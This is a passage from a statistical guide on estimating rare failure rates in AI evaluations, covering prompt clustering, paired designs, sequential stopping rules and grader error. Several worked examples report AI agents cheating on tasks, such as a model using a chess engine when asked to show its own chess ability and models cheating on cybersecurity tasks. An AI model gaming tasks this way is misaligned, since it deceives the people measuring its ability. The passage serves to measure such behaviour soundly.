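For rare failures, the number of prompts that fail matters more than the total number of prompts. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 prompts from the earlier population 100 times each. The test produces about 30 failures, but on average only three of the 300 prompts can fail, so the relative standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 60%. By direct calculation, the clustered 95% interval contains the true rate only about 85% of the time. If no prompt fails, the clustered interval shrinks to a single point, as the Wald interval does.

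The evaluator can avoid estimating ρ by counting a prompt as a failure if any of its runs failed, then applying the Clopper–Pearson bound to the number of failing prompts. For three failing prompts out of 300, the upper bound is 2.6%. This also bounds the failure rate per run, because a prompt is no less likely to fail at least once in 100 runs than in a single run. The bound is far above the per-run rate if failing prompts fail on only a tenth of their runs, but it is valid as long as the evaluator drew the prompts independently.

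## Testing conditions on the same prompts or on different ones

An evaluator testing whether a deadline raises a failure rate can run separate sets of prompts with and without the deadline, or run every prompt both ways. With many runs per prompt, using the same prompts for both conditions can reduce the number of prompts needed more than tenfold. The estimated ratio of the two failure rates may then depend on only two or three prompts.

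### Why prompt variation cancels

Suppose that prompt i fails with probability p_i in the reference condition and R × p_i in the tested condition, so the condition multiplies every prompt's failure rate by the same R. Each condition has J prompts with m runs each. By the delta method, the variance of the estimated log ratio is

Separate prompts: (2V + W/m) / J

Shared prompts: (W/m) / J

V is Var(p_i)/p0², the variance between prompts relative to the squared base rate. W is the relative variance from randomness between runs of the same prompt, summed over the two conditions. With separate prompts, V counts twice because each condition has its own random draw of prompts. With shared prompts, a draw with many failure-prone prompts raises both rates by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change.

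When failures are rare, the probability R/(1 + R) from the exact test applies to every shared prompt. Prompts that fail more often contribute more failures, but each prompt's failures divide between the conditions in the same proportion on average.

In the population from the previous section, one prompt in 100 fails with probability 0.1 and the rest never fail. If the condition doubles that probability to 0.2, V is 99 and W is 1,300. To detect the doubling with 80% power at the 5% level, the variance of the log ratio has to be (ln 2)²/7.85, or 0.061.

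| Runs per prompt in each condition | Separate prompts, per condition | Shared prompts, in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,500 | 21,200 |
| 10 | 5,360 | 2,120 |
| 100 | 3,450 | 212 |
| 1,000 | 3,260 | 21 |

With 100 runs per prompt, 94% of the variance in the separate design comes from the choice of prompts. The 3,450 prompts per condition are more than the 2,650 in the previous section because doubling each prompt's failure rate also raises the intra-cluster correlation (ρ) in the tested condition from about 0.1 to 0.2. The previous section assumed the same ρ in both conditions.

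For shared prompts, the sample-size formula for independent trials gives a slightly larger figure of 24,500 runs per condition, or 245 prompts with 100 runs each. The figure is larger because the formula assumes failures are rare even on the prompts that can fail.

Even 245 prompts are slightly too few for 80% power, because the number that can fail averages only 2.45 and varies from sample to sample. About 9% of samples contain no prompt that can fail, and another 21% contain exactly one. This variation lowers the power to about 70%, and raising it to 80% takes roughly 300 to 340 prompts. The last row of the table is useless in practice, because 81% of samples of 21 prompts would contain no prompt that can fail.

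When both conditions are run on the same prompts, the analysis has to take that into account. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test does so by comparing the conditions within each prompt and adding up the results. Suppose a prompt is run m times in each condition and fails k times in total. If the condition makes no difference, the tested condition should have k/2 of those failures on average, with variance k(2m − k)/(4(2m − 1)). For example, if two prompts each fail in 10 of 100 reference runs and 20 of 100 tested runs, the tested condition has 10 more failures than expected. The standard deviation is 3.6, so the excess is 2.8 standard deviations. Prompts that never fail change neither the excess nor the standard deviation.

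### When the ratio varies between prompts

A deadline might triple the failure rate on one prompt and leave another unchanged. If prompt i has its own ratio R_i, the overall ratio is an average weighted by the prompts' reference failure rates:

R = Σ p_i R_i / Σ p_i

The prompts that already fail most often therefore dominate the overall ratio. If half of the failing prompts fail 10% of the time and have a ratio of 1, and the other half fail 1% of the time and have a ratio of 5, the overall ratio is only 1.36. A different mix of prompts would give a different ratio even if the condition had exactly the same effect on each prompt.

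Variation in R_i also restores some of the variance that sharing prompts removed. Suppose half of the failing prompts in the earlier example have a ratio of 1 and half have a ratio of 3, so the average is still 2. With 100 runs per prompt and condition, detecting this average effect takes about 620 shared prompts instead of 212. Even with unlimited runs, the evaluator would need at least about 410, because there must be enough failing prompts to average over the different ratios. If a sample contains just two failing prompts, there is a 50% chance that both have the same ratio, and the evaluator will then conclude either that the condition triples the failure rate or that it has no effect.

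The evaluator can allow for this variation by treating each prompt as one observation. If prompt i fails k₀ᵢ times in the reference condition and k₁ᵢ times in the tested condition, and the totals are k₀ and k₁, the standard error of the log ratio is approximately

√(Σ (k₁ᵢ − R̂ k₀ᵢ)²) / k₁, where R̂ = k₁/k₀

Suppose only three of 245 prompts produce any failures. In 100 runs each per condition, they fail 10, 8 and 12 times under the reference condition and 20, 25 and 11 times under the tested one. The totals are 30 and 56, for a ratio of 1.9. Pooling the failures as if they were independent gives a 95% interval from 1.2 to 2.9. But the ratios for the individual prompts are 2.0, 3.1 and 0.9, and the formula above, corrected for having only three contributing prompts, gives an interval from 0.44 to 7.9. The narrow interval describes the condition's effect on these three prompts, and the wide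 one describes its average effect on prompts of this kind. Three prompts are too few for even the wide interval to be reliable.

A significant result from a test within prompts is therefore evidence only against the hypothesis that the condition has no effect on any of these prompts. If the condition halved the failure rate on some prompts and raised it by half on others, the test would often be significant even though the average ratio across the population was 1.

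Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, gave OpenAI's Astra model a task described as a test of its own ability to play chess. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 runs. When Hoang added a definition of "own ability" to the task, Astra used the engine in none of five runs. If the definition had made no difference, the probability of a split this extreme would be 1 in 53,130. This is strong evidence that the definition changed Astra's behaviour on this prompt, but it doesn't measure how much a similar clarification would change behaviour on other tasks.

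Ratios can also vary between models. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, 1,518 runs in total. Instructions against cheating lowered the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, a ratio of about 0.26, but cheating increased in four models. Those four increases are much less certain than the overall reduction because each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions.

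### Single runs and McNemar's test

When each prompt is run once in each condition, the pair of runs has four possible outcomes: both pass, both fail, only the reference run fails, or only the tested run fails. McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, in which exactly one run fails. It applies the earlier coin-toss test to these pairs and again needs at least six of them.

The earlier example needs about 21,200 shared prompts with one run in each condition. On average, 17 of these prompts fail only in the reference condition, 38 fail only in the tested condition, and four fail in both. The ratio of the discordant counts is 2.25, higher than the true failure-rate ratio of 2, because it leaves out the joint failures. An evaluator who uses McNemar's test should still calculate the failure-rate ratio from all the failures.

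Pairing lowers the required number of prompts by only 13%, from 24,500 to 21,200. Miller gives the reason in a formula for the difference between two average scores:

Var(paired) = Var(unpaired) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)/n

Here x_A and x_B are a prompt's expected scores in the two conditions. Pairing removes the variance from differences between prompts, but not the variance from randomness between runs. If scores don't vary between runs and have a correlation of 0.5 between conditions, the formula implies that pairing halves the variance. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, which doesn't follow from the formula. With single runs and rare failures, nearly all the variance comes from randomness between runs, so pairing removes little of it.

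For rare failures, the covariance is almost equal to the probability that both runs of a prompt fail, which in the example is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.0002. Pairing reduces the variance by twice the covariance, or 0.0004 per prompt, which is 13% of the unpaired variance of about 0.003. If the same overall failure rates came from ten times as many prompts, each failing a tenth as often, joint failures would be ten times rarer and pairing would reduce the variance by only 1.3%. Pairing single runs can't make up for a small number of failures, but it is still worth doing when both conditions can use the same prompts, because it requires no extra runs.

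Planners often express the power of McNemar's test in terms of the discordance rate d, the share of pairs in which exactly one run fails. *PolyRoute* (Khan and K S, 2026), a multilingual test of sorting customer messages by department, gives the smallest detectable difference as about 3.42√(d/n) for 80% power at the 1% level. At the 5% level, the multiplier is 2.80. If joint failures are rare enough to ignore, d is p0(1 + R). Setting the difference p0(R − 1) equal to 2.80√(d/n) and solving for n then gives the earlier difference formula for two independent groups, so pairing does not reduce the required sample size in this case.

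Khan and K S's test has 322 messages. On average, two of the five best fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6% of the messages, and the formula gives a smallest detectable difference of 3.6 points too. The largest gap between these systems is 2.8 points, so the test can't rank them. Much of the disagreement may come from chance in training, since copies of one system trained with different random seeds disagree on 2.7% of the messages.

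The formula gives impossible results when there are too few discordant pairs. For the 322 messages, at a discordance rate of 3%, it gives a smallest detectable difference of 3.3 points, but two systems that disagree on 3% of the messages can't differ in accuracy by more than 3 points. This happens with fewer than about 12 discordant pairs at the 1% significance level, and fewer than about eight at the 5% level. Evaluators of rare failures will often have that few, and should calculate the power from the exact binomial probabilities instead.

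### One study with both kinds of comparison

Many evaluations contain both designs, because every model answers the same prompts while other features, such as topic or language, differ between prompts. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) used a different analysis for each kind of comparison. Żatuchin asked four models to recommend estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers in European cities, and recorded whether each answer named an individual. Each model answered each of the 120 prompts five times, giving 2,400 answers.

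Models named someone in 25.8% of the answers. Naming someone is neither a failure nor rare, but clustering by prompt reduces the effective sample size in the same way. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so with 20 answers per prompt the design effect was 5.90, and the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones.

Each prompt concerns only one profession, so comparing professions means comparing different prompts. Models named an individual in 35.4% of answers about estate agents and 9.1% of answers about insurance brokers. Żatuchin divided the usual test statistic by a design effect of 5.41, and the difference was still significant (p = 0.00000006). The differences between countries were smaller, and only two of the six comparisons remained significant after corrections for clustering and multiple tests.

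The design effect for a comparison between groups of prompts should be calculated from the variation within each group. Pooling the groups to calculate a single correlation counts a real difference between them as variation between prompts, which inflates the correction and can hide the difference. In a comparison of English and Lithuanian prompts about Vilnius, the design effect was 3.83 within the groups and 5.35 when they were pooled.

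All four models got the same prompts, so Żatuchin tested the differences between them by shuffling the outcomes within each prompt 20,000 times and checking how often the shuffled data differed as much as the real data. The naming rates ranged from 9.3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 38.0% for Grok 4.5, a difference that shuffling almost never produced. Żatuchin points out that dividing by the design effect would have been a mistake here, because using the same prompts makes comparisons between models more precise.

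Żatuchin makes that mistake in a secondary analysis of a rarer outcome, whether an answer named someone from a list of 939 professionals. This happened in 4.8% of answers overall, and in 3.2% to 6.7% for each of the four models. Żatuchin divided the test statistic by the design effect, which reduced it from 12.4 to 2.05 (p = 0.56), and concluded that the models couldn't be distinguished on this outcome. Without the division, p is about 0.006, and a test within prompts would probably give a still smaller value. The wrong correction can therefore hide a real difference between models.

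Translated prompts are an intermediate case, because a question and its translation form a matched pair but are still two different prompts. Żatuchin had nine such pairs, with 20 answers to each version. Models named an individual in 66 of 180 answers in English and 28 of 180 in the local language. A test that treats all 360 answers as independent gives p = 0.000007. Correcting for the design effect raises p to 0.074. If each pair counts as one observation, p is 0.095, which is how often randomly reversing the direction of the nine differences would give an average at least this large.

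The language effect also varied between cities. Across all prompts, including those without an exact translation, models named someone in 19.0% of English answers and 1.7% of Dutch answers about Amsterdam, a ratio of about 11. For Warsaw, the rates were 29.0% in English and 36.7% in Polish, a ratio of 0.8 that isn't significantly different from 1. An overall ratio would describe neither city well and would depend largely on which cities were in the sample.

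### Comparing models on 25 shared scenarios

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. One test measures the share of runs in which an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, the lowest of 20 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). That is about five times Astra's score.

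The uncertainty in that ratio depends on the number of runs and on how the cheating is spread over the scenarios. The tracker's overview doesn't give the number of runs. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, but not how many variants there were. With one variant per scenario, each model would have 125 runs, and its score could only be a multiple of 0.8%. The 4.1% score isn't a multiple of 0.8%, and neither is the 1.1% score of GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, so at least some scenarios must have several variants, unless Gray Swan left out some runs.

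The published confidence interval is a better guide to how much information the test contains. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. If this is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, which is what roughly 140 independent runs would give. If Astra and Fable had each had 140 independent runs on separate prompts, Astra's score would correspond to about one failure and Fable's to about six. The exact test gives a 6 to 1 split a p-value of 12.5%, so the difference wouldn't be significant.

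Because the models share scenarios, the real comparison could be stronger, but the averages don't show whether it is. A score of 4.1% over 25 scenarios could come from one scenario in which Fable always cheats, or from ten in which it cheats about 10% of the time. If Fable cheated more than Astra in ten scenarios and less in none, a test that treats each scenario as one observation would give p = 0.002. If the whole gap came from one scenario, that test would provide no evidence of a difference in new scenarios, however many runs Gray Swan had made. Such a gap could also be fragile. Adding one definition to Hoang's chess prompt moved Astra from always using the engine to never using it, and a change like that in one of 25 scenarios would move a model's score by 4 percentage points.

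The averages alone therefore don't establish that Astra cheats less than Fable on these scenarios, that it would cheat less on new ones, or that the true ratio is close to five. Testing the first claim requires the number of runs and the number of cheating runs for each model on each scenario. Testing the second also depends on how well the 25 scenarios represent other tasks, and the scenarios may not be fully independent because they share only 11 environments. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes its full data for each model and environment, which would at least allow a comparison within environments. Outsiders can't add runs themselves because Gray Swan keeps the test items private to prevent them from entering training data.

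Larger gaps can be interpreted with much less detail. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%, 62 points above Astra. Each scenario can contribute at most 4 points to that gap, so Flash must have cheated more often than Astra in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios.

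## Stopping rules that depend on the results

The sample sizes in the earlier sections depend on the failure rate, which the evaluator is usually trying to estimate. The evaluator can avoid guessing it by using the results to decide when to stop testing, but the analysis then has to account for the stopping rule.

### Sampling until enough failures have occurred

Inverse binomial sampling, which dates from a 1945 paper by Haldane, fixes the number of failures r and lets the number of trials N vary. On average, N is r/p, where p is the true failure rate. The evaluator estimates this rate as (r − 1)/(N − 1) rather than r/N, which would be slightly too high on average because the last trial is always a failure.

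This method gives the same relative precision at any low failure rate. If the rate is ten times lower, the waits between failures are about ten times longer, so N grows tenfold but its relative variation stays the same. Mendo gives an upper limit of 1/(r − 2) for the variance of the estimate divided by the squared rate. A relative standard error of 20% therefore takes 27 failures, which means 27,000 trials on average at a rate of 0.1% and 270,000 at 0.01%. No fixed number of trials can guarantee this precision, because any fixed number is too small if the rate is low enough.

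The disadvantage is that the evaluator can't predict how many trials the test will need. When the test stops at r = 27 failures, the standard deviation of the number of trials N is about 19% of its average, and a system that never fails would keep the test running forever. The evaluator can set a maximum number of trials and, if the test reaches it, report the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate based on the failures seen so far.

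The stopping rule also changes the upper bound calculated from the same data. Suppose the only failure in 3,000 trials occurs on the last one. If the evaluator had planned to run 3,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.16%. If the evaluator had planned to stop at the first failure, the bound is 0.10%, because the last trial had to be a failure and the evidence consists of the 2,999 trials without one before it.

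To compare two conditions, the evaluator can run equal numbers of trials in each until the two together have produced 74 failures, then apply the exact test. This gives about 83% power to detect a doubling of the failure rate at any low base rate.

### Estimating a ratio with guaranteed precision

*Efficient estimation of relative risk, odds ratio and their logarithms* (Mendo, 2026) extends inverse sampling to the ratio of two rates. The procedure picks one of the two conditions at random, runs a trial, and repeats this until a trial fails. It then records whether the failure came from the "tested" or "reference" condition and starts again. Each recorded label is "tested" with probability R/(1 + R), as in the exact test, so the odds of that label equal the ratio R.

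Mendo estimates these odds with two rounds of inverse sampling. The first round continues until r + 1 labels are "tested", which takes V′ labels. The second uses new labels and continues until r − 1 are "reference", which takes V″ labels. The estimate is

R̂ = rV″ / ((r − 1)(V′ − 1))

The average of V″ is (r − 1)(1 + R), and the average of 1/(V′ − 1) is R/(r(1 + R)). The rounds are independent, so the average of R̂ is exactly R. The variance of R̂ divided by R² is below 1/(r − 1), whatever the two rates are.

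For a relative error of 30%, the relative variance has to be at most 0.09, which requires r = 13. If the tested condition fails 0.2% of the time and the reference 0.1%, the average number of trials in each condition is

14/0.002 + 12/0.001 = 19,000

Running the trials in pairs, one from each condition, adds fewer than 100 pairs on average. The delta method shows that a planner who knew both rates could reach a relative error of 30% with a fixed sample of about 16,700 pairs. If both rates were ten times lower than expected, that fixed sample would have a relative error of about 95%, whereas Mendo's procedure would continue to about 190,000 pairs and its guarantee would still hold.

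For a 20% target and rates of 1% or less, Mendo shows that even the best fixed-size estimator would need at least 91.5% as many pairs. Mendo's 2025 method instead starts with a pilot round to help divide the trials between the conditions in a chosen proportion, but is less efficient for rare failures.

A relative error of 30% is still too large to detect a doubling reliably. With 19,000 trials per condition, the power is only about 70%. The guarantee also assumes independent trials, so each trial should use a newly drawn prompt.

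### Unplanned looks at the results

An ordinary significance test assumes a single analysis at the end. An evaluator who tests the data every few thousand trials and stops at the first significant result is more likely to get a false alarm, because each test adds another chance of one. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) shows that when two equally effective treatments are compared at the 5% level at each analysis, the false-alarm rate is 8% with two equally spaced analyses, 14% with five and 19% with ten. The rate approaches 100% as the number of analyses increases without limit.

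*Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports similar figures for yes-or-no outcomes, with false-alarm rates above 8% for two looks and above 11% for four. Looking at results early was common in the cancer trials that Pocock surveyed. Of 40 investigators, 33 analysed results while the trial was running, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had no such rule.

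### Retesting after a fix

Zero-failure tests have a similar problem when a developer sees a failure, changes the system and starts the test again. Suppose the system fails at exactly the permitted rate of 0.1% and none of the changes affects that rate. Each attempt has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. The chance of having passed is about 10% after two attempts, 23% after five and 40% after ten. Failed attempts are short, averaging about 840 trials, because each one ends at its first failure. A developer who keeps trying will eventually pass, after about 19,000 trials in total on average.

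The developer releases whichever version passes, and the chance that at least one version above the limit passes grows with the number of attempts. The developer could argue that a fixed system is a new system and deserves a new test, but this only ensures that each version above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

The developer can restore the guarantee by dividing the 5% among the attempts in advance. If the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, the total never exceeds 5%. The first attempt then needs about 3,700 trials without a failure, the second 4,400 and the third 5,100, and each further attempt needs about 700 more than the one before. Every attempt also needs new prompts, since a fix aimed at the prompts that failed may do nothing for others.

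### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War. It compares two specific failure rates by updating a likelihood ratio after every trial. Suppose an evaluator wants to distinguish a good rate of 0.05% from a bad rate of 0.1%. Each clean trial multiplies the ratio of good to bad by 0.9995/0.999, or about 1.0005, and each failure halves it, because a failure is half as likely at the good rate.

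Let α be the permitted chance of passing a bad system and β the permitted chance of failing a good one. The system passes when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and fails when it falls to β/(1 − α). With α = 5% and β = 20%, these limits are 16 and 0.21. A system without failures passes after about 5,500 trials, and each failure adds about 1,400 trials. A system fails the test if its third failure comes within about the first 1,040 trials, or its fourth within about 2,430.

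The fixed-size test for the same pair of rates, described earlier, takes 19,400 trials and allows 12 failures. By direct calculation, Wald's test averages about 13,400 trials if the system is good and 8,100 if it is bad. Wald's limits are approximate, so the actual error rates are 5.3% and 16% instead of 5% and 20%. The test also has no maximum length, and *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials* notes that it is close to optimal only at the two stated rates. Here it averages about 14,300 trials at an intermediate rate of 0.072%.

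Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, prove that when both error rates are equal, Wald's test reduces the average number of observations by 36% to 75%. The saving is 51% when both error rates are 5%, and it approaches 75% only at extremely small error rates. These results are for a continuous process that approximates many trial-by-trial tests. The paper's formulas for unequal error rates give savings of 38% and 57% for the example above, compared with 31% and 58% when calculated directly.

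Wald's test can also compare two conditions using only which condition each failure came from. To distinguish a doubling from no effect, each failure in the tested condition multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4/3, and each failure in the reference condition multiplies it by 2/3. With a 2.5% chance of falsely reporting an increase and 80% power, Wald's approximation gives an average of about 43 failures if the rate doubles and 25 if it doesn't change. The fixed design needs 74 failures if the rate doubles. At a base rate of 0.1%, detecting a doubling would take about 14,500 trials per condition on average, instead of 24,500.

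*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses Wald's test to check whether an AI agent has become worse after an update. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run can cost $5 to $15, so checking 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. In experiments with five models and three scenarios, the test reduced the number of runs by 78%. This exceeds the theoretical maximum of 75%, which can happen if the agents' true success rates were further apart than the two rates in the test, or if the fixed-size comparison used more runs than necessary. The reduction may therefore be smaller when the agents' success rates are closer together.

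### Planned looks

Group-sequential designs allow a few looks at the data and use a stricter significance level at each, so that the total false-alarm rate stays at about 5%. *Chapter 11 Sequential methods and trial protocols*, from an online textbook, lists the levels for five looks under three common rules.

| Rule | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 1.58% | 1.58% | 1.58% | 1.58% | 1.58% |
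| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.0005% | 0.13% | 0.85% | 2.28% | 4.17% |
| Haybittle–Peto | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |

Pocock illustrates the effect with a lymphoma trial in which tumours responded in 23 of 67 patients on one treatment and 31 of 59 on the other. The difference is significant at the 5% level in a single analysis, but not at the 1.58% level required when the data are analysed five times.

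Pocock's rule makes early stopping easier but requires a larger maximum sample. With three looks and 90% power, the same chapter gives a maximum 15% above the fixed sample size. The average sample size is 28% below the fixed size if the effect is real and 14% above it if there is no effect. O'Brien–Fleming limits increase the maximum sample by less. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the plan for a trial of when to start dialysis, has three analyses and needs 560 patients instead of 546. Weigl and Ponocny (2020), in *Group Sequential Designs Applied in Psychological Research*, note that the Haybittle–Peto rule slightly exceeds the intended false-alarm rate unless the final level is adjusted.

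The dialysis trial schedules its looks after 90, 180 and 270 deaths rather than after fixed numbers of patients. Evaluators of rare failures can likewise schedule looks by the number of failures. If a test has five looks and expects 74 failures in total, the first look comes after about 15. Under Pocock's rule, an evaluator using the exact test can stop at that look if the failures split 13 to 2 or more unevenly. Under O'Brien–Fleming, the evaluator can't stop there, because even a split of 15 to 0 isn't significant at the required 0.0005% level. The first look should then come later, since one after 15 failures is useless.

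### Intervals and tests that are valid at every look

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. An evaluator can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop for any reason. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction that divides the permitted error δ among all possible sample sizes, with size n receiving δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). The interval after n trials is the observed rate plus or minus √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)).

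At 1,000 trials, this interval is about 2.2 times as wide as the matching interval for a fixed sample. It is also unsuitable for rare failures, because its width doesn't shrink when the observed rate is low. A system with no failures would need about 19 million trials before the upper end fell to 0.1%, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three.

A likelihood ratio works much better. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a bet against a hypothesis. The evaluator starts with a score of 1 and, after each trial, multiplies it by the probability of the result under an alternative rate, divided by the probability of the same result at the limit. If the true rate is at or above the limit, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the evaluator checks it. Statisticians call such a score an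 e-process.

The number of trials needed depends on the alternative rate the evaluator bets on. If the evaluator bets on a rate of zero, supporting a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure, the same as in the zero-failure test, but a single failure permanently reduces the score to zero. The table shows the trials needed to support a limit of 0.1% with less extreme bets.

| Failures seen | Fixed in advance | Bet on 0.01% | Bet on 0.05% |
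|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3,300 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 5,900 | 7,400 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 8,400 | 8,800 |
| 3 | 7,800 | 11,000 | 10,100 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 16,100 | 12,900 |

An evaluator who bets on 0.01% needs only about 11% more clean trials than in the zero-failure test and can continue after a failure. Unlike the fixed tests, the e-process can end in any row of the table. A second team can also run a follow-up experiment and multiply its score by the first team's, as *Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2026) explains.

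The average number of trials is roughly ln(1/α) divided by the average increase in the score's logarithm per trial. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) proves that tests in a related class cannot have a lower average when their power is close to one. For a limit of 0.1% and a bet on the true rate, the formula gives about 4,500 trials if that rate is 0.01% and 19,500 if it is 0.05%.

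The same formula explains why audits of common failures can be short. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues tested for subgroups of inputs on which a system performs below a target. In simulations with a known weak subgroup, the test reached a conclusion after 15 to 25 observations. They also audited a system that extracts social information from clinical notes, where agreement with human annotators ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The formula gives about 17 observations for a category with 58% agreement and a target of 83%. Their adaptive method searches for weak subgroups, so its results don't estimate the overall failure rate.

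Other recent methods reduce the number of graded answers needed to estimate a benchmark score. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses earlier models' answers to choose questions and builds a confidence sequence from the results. *CELEUS* (2026) selects informative questions and uses predicted scores for the rest, and it reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer graded samples than other methods. To generalize beyond its pool of N questions, CELEUS adds a margin of √(ln(2/α₂)/(2N)), where α₂ is the error assigned to that step. With 10,000 questions and α₂ = 2.5%, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points. That is acceptable for an accuracy of 80%, but it is fifteen times a failure rate of 0.1%.

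## How grading errors distort rare failure rates and their ratios

The calculations so far assume that the grader is always right. When failures are rare, a grader that is right 99.9% of the time can still report many more false failures than real ones. Running more trials makes the observed rate more precise but doesn't reduce the bias from grading errors.

### The observed rate

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of non-failures that it passes. With probability p, a trial is a real failure, and the grader flags it with a probability equal to the sensitivity. With probability 1 − p, it is not a failure, and the grader flags it by mistake with probability 1 − specificity, called f below. The observed rate is therefore

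q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p)(1 − specificity)

Suppose the grader catches every failure and has a specificity of 99.9%, so f is 0.001. A condition doubles the true failure rate from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The observed rates are

0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0011

0.0002 + 0.9998 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0012

The observed ratio is about 1.09, although the true ratio is 2. About 91% of the flags in the reference condition and 83% in the tested condition are false. These false flags add nearly the same amount to both rates, which pulls the observed ratio towards 1.

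The table shows how this depends on specificity when p0 is 0.01%, the true ratio is 2 and the grader catches every failure. The last column applies the earlier log-ratio formula to the observed rates.

| Specificity | False share of reference flags | Observed ratio | Trials per condition for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2 | 245,000 |
| 99.999% | 9% | 1.91 | 260,000 |
| 99.99% | 50% | 1.5 | 400,000 |
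| 99.9% | 91% | 1.09 | 1.8 million |
| 99% | 99% | 1.01 | 16 million |

The ratio stays nearly intact only if the false-positive rate f is about a tenth of the base rate or less. The distortion is milder when failures are common, but it doesn't disappear. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* gives an example with event rates of 10% and 5%, where a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% reduce the true ratio of 2 to 1.46.

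A grader's record on an easier test can be very misleading. Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, show that the observed ratio depends on the grader only through Λ, its sensitivity divided by f:

observed ratio = R − (R − 1) / (1 + p0(Λ − 1))

The odds that a flag is correct equal Λ times the odds that a trial is a failure. Suppose 80% of a grader's flags are correct on a test set in which 5% of trials are failures. Λ is then 76. If the grader keeps the same error rates when only 0.01% of trials are failures, fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct, and doubling the failure rate will multiply the flag rate by only 1.007.

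### Missed failures

If the grader never raises a false flag, the observed failure rate is the true rate p × sensitivity. When sensitivity is the same in both conditions, it cancels, so missed failures don't change the ratio. They do leave fewer failures to compare, so at 80% sensitivity the evaluator needs 25% more trials for the same power.

Simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* show the same contrast between the two kinds of error. With perfect specificity and equal sensitivity in both groups, the estimated odds ratio was typically only 1% to 3% too high. With 99% specificity, it was 8% to 38% too high, making the vaccine look less effective than it was.

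Missed failures matter more for an upper bound. A trial avoids a flag with probability 1 − p × sensitivity, so the 95% bound after n trials without a flag is about

3 / (n × sensitivity)

At a sensitivity of 80%, ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes 3,750 trials with no detected failures, instead of 3,000. The evaluator also has to estimate the sensitivity, usually from a small set of known failures. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, a classifier finds 88% of 30 known cases, and the Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 72% to 96%. Using the lower end raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.2/n, where n is the number of trials. Since the true sensitivity could be even lower, the confidence in that bound is about 92.5% rather than 95%.

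### Rechecking the flagged trials

The easiest way to remove false flags is to have a person recheck every flag. In the example with a specificity of 99.9%, 245,000 trials in each condition produce about 560 flags in total. If the person rejects all the false ones, the expected counts are 24.5 and 49 real failures, and the comparison regains its full power. Reaching the same power without rechecking takes about 1.8 million trials per condition, so about 560 human checks replace roughly three million trials.

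If the person wrongly confirms 5% of the false flags, each condition gains about 12 false failures, and the expected ratio falls from 2 to 1.67. False flags may also be harder to judge than ordinary trials. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that uses a language model to estimate how often users see forbidden content. When experts review the system's false flags, they typically find borderline material rather than plainly harmless posts.

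Rechecking flagged trials can't recover failures that the grader missed. Finding those requires checking a random sample of the unflagged trials, which takes much more work. Suppose an evaluator confirms 10 failures among the flags from 100,000 trials, then checks 3,000 unflagged trials and finds no failures. By the rule of three, the missed-failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, ten times the confirmed rate. To show that the grader missed no more failures than it caught, the evaluator would have to check about 30,000 unflagged trials and find no failures.

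Labellers also tend to answer "negative" more often when positive cases are rare, as with certain abnormal blood cells (*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, 2026), so they miss more of those cases. Labellers who see the same low rate can make the same mistakes, so a second opinion helps less than it would if their errors were independent. This is a greater problem for unflagged trials than for flagged ones, where real failures are less rare (9% to 17% of trials in the example).

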